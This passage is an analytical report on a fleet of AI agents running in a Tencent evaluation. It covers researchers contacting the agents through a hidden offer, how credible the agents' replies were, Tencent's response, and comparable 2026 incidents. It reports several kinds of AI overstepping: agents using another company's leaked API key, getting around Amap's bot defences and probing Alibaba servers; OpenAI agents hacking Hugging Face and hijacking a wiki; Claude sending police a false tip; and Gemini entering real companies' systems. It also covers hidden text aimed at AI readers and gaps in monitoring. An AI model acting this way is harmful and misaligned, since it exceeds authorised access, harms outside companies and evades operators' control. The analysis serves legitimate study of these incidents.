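Several agents denied belonging to a fleet, some forcefully. According to 钛媒体, one told the researchers that it was a single session and "not the fleet you are investigating". FintecDaily treats such denials as a sign that models disguise themselves strategically. But agents in a fleet, as the researchers define it, need not communicate with each other, so an agent might have no way of knowing the others exist, and "a single session" would accurately describe everything it could see. The denial suggests that this agent knew it was dealing with investigators, either from the report or from the wording of their questions, and so was not completely fooled by the hidden offer.

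Some of the denials could also have been true. Any AI tool that opened the report could find the hidden text, including an assistant that a reader had asked to summarise the page. A reader's Claude Code session would be right to call itself Claude and deny being part of the fleet. It is hard to see why many such assistants would ask for Amap data, although the report did name Chengdu Zoo and World Park. Agent 6c22cd77 is more likely to have been part of the fleet because it had its own question about entrance labels. According to 字母AI, the researchers considered some of the agents that denied membership to be part of the fleet, but the published accounts do not explain how they decided this in each case.

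The agents repeatedly said that they were only checking public data and would not touch anything sensitive. 钛媒体 contrasts this with the fleet's use of a leaked API key. The researchers suspect that the wording came from the system prompt, and they asked Tencent about it. If it did, the testers had set at least one limit, and the run that used the leaked key either broke that limit or relied on a narrow reading of "sensitive". However, an agent asking a stranger for help has reason to describe its request as harmless even without such an instruction. The agents that gave these assurances may also have had nothing to do with the key.

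### How far the replies count as evidence

The researchers put their offer in the preliminary report, so the agents that responded had probably read a page that already named Tencent Cloud and the hysandbox-ats proxy. When 6c22cd77 called its sandbox "Tencent hysandbox", it could have been repeating the report. It could also have found the name on its own, because a proxy can add its name to the replies it passes back as well as to outgoing requests. Since either is possible, the answer adds little to the case for tracing the agents to Tencent, which depends on technical records that the researchers could examine without asking an agent.

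The reference to a MITM proxy may be a little more useful. An agent can detect that a proxy is decrypting its traffic by inspecting the certificates its sandbox receives, and the description fits the technical evidence. But a model that has read about a proxy adding lines to encrypted requests could also reasonably guess this.

The output of the two commands could have been better evidence, because a list of running programs might have included names that the researchers had not published and that Tencent could later confirm. The agent refused to provide the output. Even if it had agreed, the researchers would have needed some way to check the list, because a language model can write a convincing one without running the command.

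The order of the messages also weakens the agent's confirmation. The researchers sent their results before the agent said its own matched, so a model that tends to agree with people could have reported a match without having a second source. The researchers could have tested this by asking for the agent's number before sending theirs.

The agents' statements about their sandboxes deserve more trust than their statements about their operators' motives. An agent can run commands to examine parts of its sandbox, so it may have good grounds for saying that it has no direct internet connection. It has no similar way to check why its operator wants an answer, and may guess if its instructions do not include the reason.

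字母AI reports that the agents were more willing to talk when the researchers wrote in Chinese and offered help. This is plausible, but about ten requests are too few to measure the effect reliably. If the pattern is real, it is also a reason to treat the agents' answers with caution, since an agent that says more to a helpful stranger may be giving useful information or just the answer the stranger seems to want.

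The agents' behavior is more convincing than their statements about themselves. They responded to an offer that people could not see, asked for specific data and answered questions in ordinary language. A conventional scraper could not have done this, so the exchange is good evidence that language models were controlling at least these runs.

The agents' behaviour also shows a security risk. They were willing to ask an unknown service for help, and someone else could have used the same trick to give them false data or harmful instructions. The refusals to run commands are somewhat reassuring, as is 6c22cd77's claim that it compared the researchers' data with another source, if true. But the same agent told a stranger the name of its sandbox and the company hosting it, which its operator may have preferred to keep private.

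### The case for and against contacting the agents

Press coverage focused on the agents' good manners. Udinmwen (2026), in *‘Thanks again for your help!’*, an article for the technology site TechRadar, emphasises that the agents thanked researchers who had misled them. According to 字母AI, the researchers were unsure whether the politeness had taken the agents time or was an effortless courtesy, but they found it touching. Developers commonly train models to be polite, so the thanks are weak evidence of goodwill and do not show that the agents had accepted the researchers' story.

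People disagree about whether deceiving an AI agent can wrong it, but the possible harms to the companies involved are easier to identify. The researchers asked an agent to run commands on another company's machines and send them the output. This resembles social engineering, in which an outsider persuades an employee to reveal information about an employer's systems. The commands would not have changed anything, and the researchers reduced the risk by asking the agent to remove confidential information. But a list of running programs can contain passwords or keys that someone typed as part of a command, and the researchers were relying on the agent to recognise them.

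钛媒体 reports that the researchers acknowledged not notifying Tencent before publishing the preliminary report. Early notice might have let Tencent stop the attempts on Amap sooner, but it might also have ended the activity before anyone outside the company could study it. On 7 October, Tencent had not yet publicly acknowledged that the agents were part of an evaluation.

The published accounts do not say whether the researchers' Claude agent or a person got the data to answer the agents' requests. Amap tries to withhold this data from automated visitors, so if the Claude agent fetched it from Amap, the researchers were using one AI agent to do for others what their report criticised. A person looking it up in a browser would have been using the site normally, although the data still ended up with the agents Amap had been blocking.

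Giving the agents data may also have affected Tencent's test. If an agent submitted an answer it had received from the researchers, a correct result would show only that it had found someone willing to help. The effect on the overall results was probably small, since there were about ten requests in a test covering more than 200 places. There may have been no effect for 6c22cd77, which said it already had the data. But Tencent could not have corrected the scores without knowing which runs had received help.

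The contact also changed the behaviour the researchers were studying. Without the hidden offer, for example, the agent that waited 45 minutes for data on Mochou Lake Park might have looked for a stored copy sooner. The preliminary report may have influenced the agents earlier, because it described several of their methods and gave some of the answers. The scans up to 4 October are therefore better evidence of how the agents behaved when left alone than anything recorded after the report came out.

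These drawbacks were probably minor, and the researchers learned things from the exchange that they could not have learned from the scans, such as how agents respond to questions about their work. The offer to look up public data is easier to defend than the request to run commands, which sought information about a private system without its owner's permission. The agents mostly refused that request.

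### The claim to be first and future contact

Eicher and colleagues write that, as far as they know, this was the first time an outside party had communicated with a running rogue agent fleet. The claim is narrow and suitably cautious. The third party's note of 5 October came earlier, but it was addressed to the operator and there is no known reply. FintecDaily goes further and calls the exchange the first two-way communication on public record between humans and AI agents running unsupervised on the open internet. That claim is much harder to support, because an agent that handles someone's email, for example, may correspond with strangers unsupervised.

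The full report includes a section on dealing with future rogue agents and a list of the researchers' questions, which other groups could reuse. The researchers also set a practical example by writing in the agents' working language, offering something the agents needed and asking them to keep secrets out of their replies.

These steps may make an agent more likely to answer, but they do not make its answers more reliable. Another group could improve on this by asking every agent the same questions and requesting details that are not yet public but can be checked later. It could also place its offer somewhere other than a report about the agents, so that the agents would not have read the researchers' conclusions before answering.

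## What Tencent said, and how the incident compares with earlier ones

### The first answers

The Swarmchasers sent Tencent questions about the agents before publishing their full report. According to 观察者网, they had received no formal reply when the report came out on 14 October.

A person close to Tencent attributed the fleet to an evaluation team separate from Hunyuan's developers. 观察者网 describes this person as having direct knowledge of the matter. According to 岳, the person also said that Tencent had reviewed the matter internally and found no evidence that the agents had worked together against a particular platform or broken into anyone else's systems.

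On 15 October, 岳 published comments from a source who confirmed the outline to National Business Daily and called the agents' behaviour normal. The source may have been the same person. By then, co-author Elasky's post about the report had 850,000 views, so Tencent had good reason to answer under its own name.

Tencent's public statement the next day agreed with the outline, but that is limited corroboration, since both accounts come from Tencent's side.

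### Tencent's statement of 16 October

Tencent's Hunyuan unit replied in a post on X. Mainland China blocks X, so Tencent was probably addressing readers abroad, although Chinese media soon reported the post.

Tencent admitted that it had used the agents to evaluate third-party models and that some of the agents had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Amir (2026) quotes the English wording in its headline, *"Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior"*. This wording does not specify which conduct Tencent meant. The company might consider reading a stored copy of a page a fair way to answer a question and object only to the attempts on Alibaba's pre-release servers, or it might object to both.

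According to The Straits Times, Tencent also denied that Hunyuan's models were involved and said its review had found no evidence of coordination or deliberate targeting.

Tencent's denial of deliberate targeting is hard to interpret. The company presumably meant that nobody had set out to attack Amap or take its data, which fits the evidence. But if the researchers reconstructed the questions correctly, answering them required figures that only Amap has, so whoever wrote them must have expected the agents to go there.

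Some Chinese coverage slightly changed the meaning of Tencent's statement. Phoenix Tech's *腾讯云声明* (2026) attributes the statement to Tencent Cloud and reports that the incident was an accident ("意外"). The word can also mean "unexpected", and 韦 uses it that way to describe the agents' browsing. In the English version, Tencent called the behaviour unintended, which is a narrower claim than calling the whole incident an accident, because the company had planned the test.

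Tencent promised to strengthen its network access controls and its monitoring of agents. No published account explains what either measure involves.

Tighter access controls could stop agents from reaching urlquery.net, but many other websites will open a page or run a program for anyone, and the agents had already tried several of them. Tencent could instead allow only a short list of sites, though that would defeat much of the purpose of a browsing test.

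Better monitoring looks more promising. The sandbox's proxy apparently decrypted outgoing traffic, so Tencent may already have been able to read the agents' requests, including the programs they packed into web addresses. An automatic check could have searched those requests for API keys or the addresses of another company's test servers. Either Tencent had no such check or nobody acted on its warnings.

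Alibaba declined to comment, according to The Straits Times. Its records might fill gaps that Tencent cannot, such as whether the pre-release servers ever responded to the agents and whether Amap's staff had noticed the traffic before it was publicly reported. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether Tencent contacted Alibaba or the company whose API key an agent had used.

The Straits Times reports that Tencent's statement is apparently the first in which a major Chinese company has acknowledged rogue actions by AI agents. DeepSeek's engineers had described similar conduct in September, but mostly on their own platform, so the claim is true only if it is limited to actions that affect outsiders. ByteDance announced a new unit for the safety of AI models and agents in the same week as Tencent's statement.

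### How fast Tencent reacted

The Swarmchasers did not notify Tencent before they published their preliminary report on 4 October. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually warn its maker privately first, because publication could help attackers exploit the flaw before the maker fixes it. That reason was weaker here because the researchers were reporting conduct rather than a flaw in a Tencent product. But a private warning would also have established when Tencent knew about the conduct.

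It is hard to judge how quickly Tencent reacted. The last recorded activity came four days after the preliminary report, and Tencent's statement came eight days after that. 钛媒体 asks why the agents kept running once the report was public, but also notes that outsiders do not know when Tencent learned of it. TechCrunch ran its story on 5 October, and reporters normally ask a company for comment before naming it, so Tencent's press office may have known by then, though the team running the test could have found out later.

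China's National Day holiday ran from 1 to 7 October, so many of the people who could have stopped the agents were probably away. The activity ended on 8 October, the first working day after the holiday. Someone may have returned to work and shut the test down, or the test may have finished on its own.

The continued activity is therefore weak evidence that Tencent ignored a warning. A fairer criticism is that Tencent failed to notice the problem on its own. Its agents had been sending programs to a public scanning site since 28 September, six days before the researchers published anything, and Tencent could have seen this in its logs.

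### "Rogue" or normal

Tencent called the conduct "unintended", which comes close to accepting the Swarmchasers' label "rogue". They apply that label to any agent that acts outside its intended scope or completes a task in an unintended way. The source who spoke to 岳 called the same conduct normal.

The use of another company's exposed API key is a good test of both descriptions because the key worked and the company had no part in the evaluation.

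The source seems to have meant by "normal" that the behaviour was acceptable, but the use of a key without its owner's permission is strong evidence that it was not. "Normal" could also mean that agents often behave like this, which may well be true. Eicher, one of the report's leaders, told reporters that the behaviour was a general property of these agents and predicted that it would continue.

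"Rogue" has a different weakness because it depends on what the operator intended. If Tencent's instructions allowed agents to use keys they found online, the agent that did so was not rogue by the Swarmchasers' definition. The definition also covers some harmless behaviour, such as reading a stored copy of a page when the operator wanted the agent to use the live one.

So readers can infer something from the word about how well Tencent controlled its agents, but little about how much harm the agents did. "Unauthorised use of a credential" is a more precise description of what happened with the API key than either side's, and it is accurate whatever the instructions were.

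### The earlier incidents of 2026

Eicher and colleagues write that the problem is not unique to Tencent and cite earlier cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elasky told reporters that the Amap incident was far smaller than OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and The Straits Times judged it less serious than the American cases.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent several days in July hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and coordinated the attack on a message board they were not supposed to have. huggingface.wtf's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which draws on METR's work, counts 1,206 agents with some involvement and about 700 that took part in the attack. 观察者网 reports that the agents ran code on several of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one for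 a time and obtained some non-public data.

A swarm of OpenAI's agents turned a German website into a bulletin board for other agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site, a programming wiki called DseWiki, in May and June, and that no one noticed until late August. OpenAI did not initially report the episode, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*.

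**Anthropic.** On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police form's spam filter caught the tip, dated 18 July, and nobody investigated it. In the same report, Anthropic described Claude models that exploited flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

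In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three real companies during a security test in May, after mistaking them for authorised targets. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that it caused no damage and that the behaviour was not misalignment. The testing company, Irregular, had given its fictional target a name that overlapped with a real web domain, and had mistakenly left internet access on in some tests.

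The Hugging Face incident was much worse than the Amap one. The attackers coordinated, broke into another company's servers and took non-public data. As far as anyone knows, the agents that queried Amap did none of these things. The German case is harder to rank because the agents apparently took no secrets from the wiki, but they filled someone else's website with thousands of edits, while the agents on Tencent's cloud did not change Amap's pages.

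The Google case more closely resembles the use of the leaked Amap key. In two of the three Gemini runs, the model found login details in public code repositories and used them to enter a company's systems. The Amap agent used nearly the same method, but its key gave access to an interface that returned photographs and the positions of entrances, rather than to a protected system.

On the other hand, Gemini's actions were easier to excuse, because its testers had told it to attack a company and their mistake led it to pick the wrong one. The agents that queried Amap had no comparable indication that a stranger's key was part of their test.

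The Philadelphia case best shows how such tests go wrong. Tencent and Anthropic both gave agents ordinary tasks on live websites, with no hacking involved. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive, but the company acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Testers can't list every undesirable action in advance, and an agent may take one they left out. Tencent has not published its instructions, so they may have had a similar gap or no restrictions at all.

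Anthropic's response was also more drastic than Tencent's. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Tencent promised better controls but did not say it would stop testing on live websites in the meantime.

Tencent acknowledged its problem publicly sooner than Google or Anthropic did. Its statement came 18 days after the first batch of scans, while Google's confirmation came about four months after the test and Anthropic's report nearly 12 weeks after the false tip. Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But Tencent deserves limited credit, because it spoke only after outsiders had published two reports. If the agents had used a scanning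 service that kept its records private, the incident might never have become public.

That also limits what anyone can conclude from the number of known incidents at each company. Before its disclosure, Google was one of the few AI labs that had not reported a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). A company with few known incidents may have safer agents, or it may have looked less carefully or not disclosed what it found.

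### Competition over agents' access to data

Tencent and Alibaba are rivals, so it was natural to suspect a commercial motive. Their rivalry now extends to whose AI agents can use whose services. The best-known example of such a dispute, according to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026), is the Doubao phone, which ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released in December 2025. Its built-in agent could see the screen and tap on it as a user would. Within days, many of China's biggest apps, including Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, its payment service Alipay and Tencent's WeChat, had blocked the phone.

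The companies that blocked the phone cited security. Apps cannot easily distinguish an agent's taps from a person's, which makes fraud easier. Defenders of the phone replied that the companies were protecting their control over users and data. Sacks finds no consensus in China about which motive matters more, and both may well be genuine. A Beijing News headline from 14 October 2026 suggests that there has since been a partial concession, with a published list of apps that the phone will not operate, including services linked to Tencent and Alibaba.

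Tencent had itself kept another company's agent out of WeChat less than a year before agents in its own test tried to get around Amap's restrictions. Some phone agents use a similar workaround. When an app doesn't work with them, they read the screen and press buttons through accessibility features designed for people with disabilities. The agents that queried Amap similarly used services that other people had built for a different purpose.

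Sacks notes that Amap supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside services. Agents can therefore use Amap through an official channel, where the company decides what data to offer and whom to charge. The anti-bot checks on Amap's web pages protect that arrangement, because developers would have less reason to use the official channel if their agents could take the same information from the website. It is unclear whether the official channel offers the entrance share.

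This gives Alibaba a commercial reason to object, but it doesn't show that Tencent was trying to steal data. Theft is unlikely because the number of places was small and the agents accepted month-old figures. Testing also gives a reason to doubt it, because a tester normally needs to know the right answer beforehand to mark an agent's answer. If Tencent's testers had looked up the entrance shares when they wrote the questions, a successful agent would only have given them a number they already had. They could also have marked the answers by comparing them with one another, but that would be a poor method when so few agents found anything.

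钛媒体 suggests that a more plausible commercial interest was the skill being tested. A company whose assistant can get practical information from a well-defended website has an advantage over one whose assistant gives up. The test could also have helped Tencent choose another developer's model for a product. 钛媒体 adds that this reasoning applies to the whole industry and does not mean that Tencent intended to obtain Alibaba's data.
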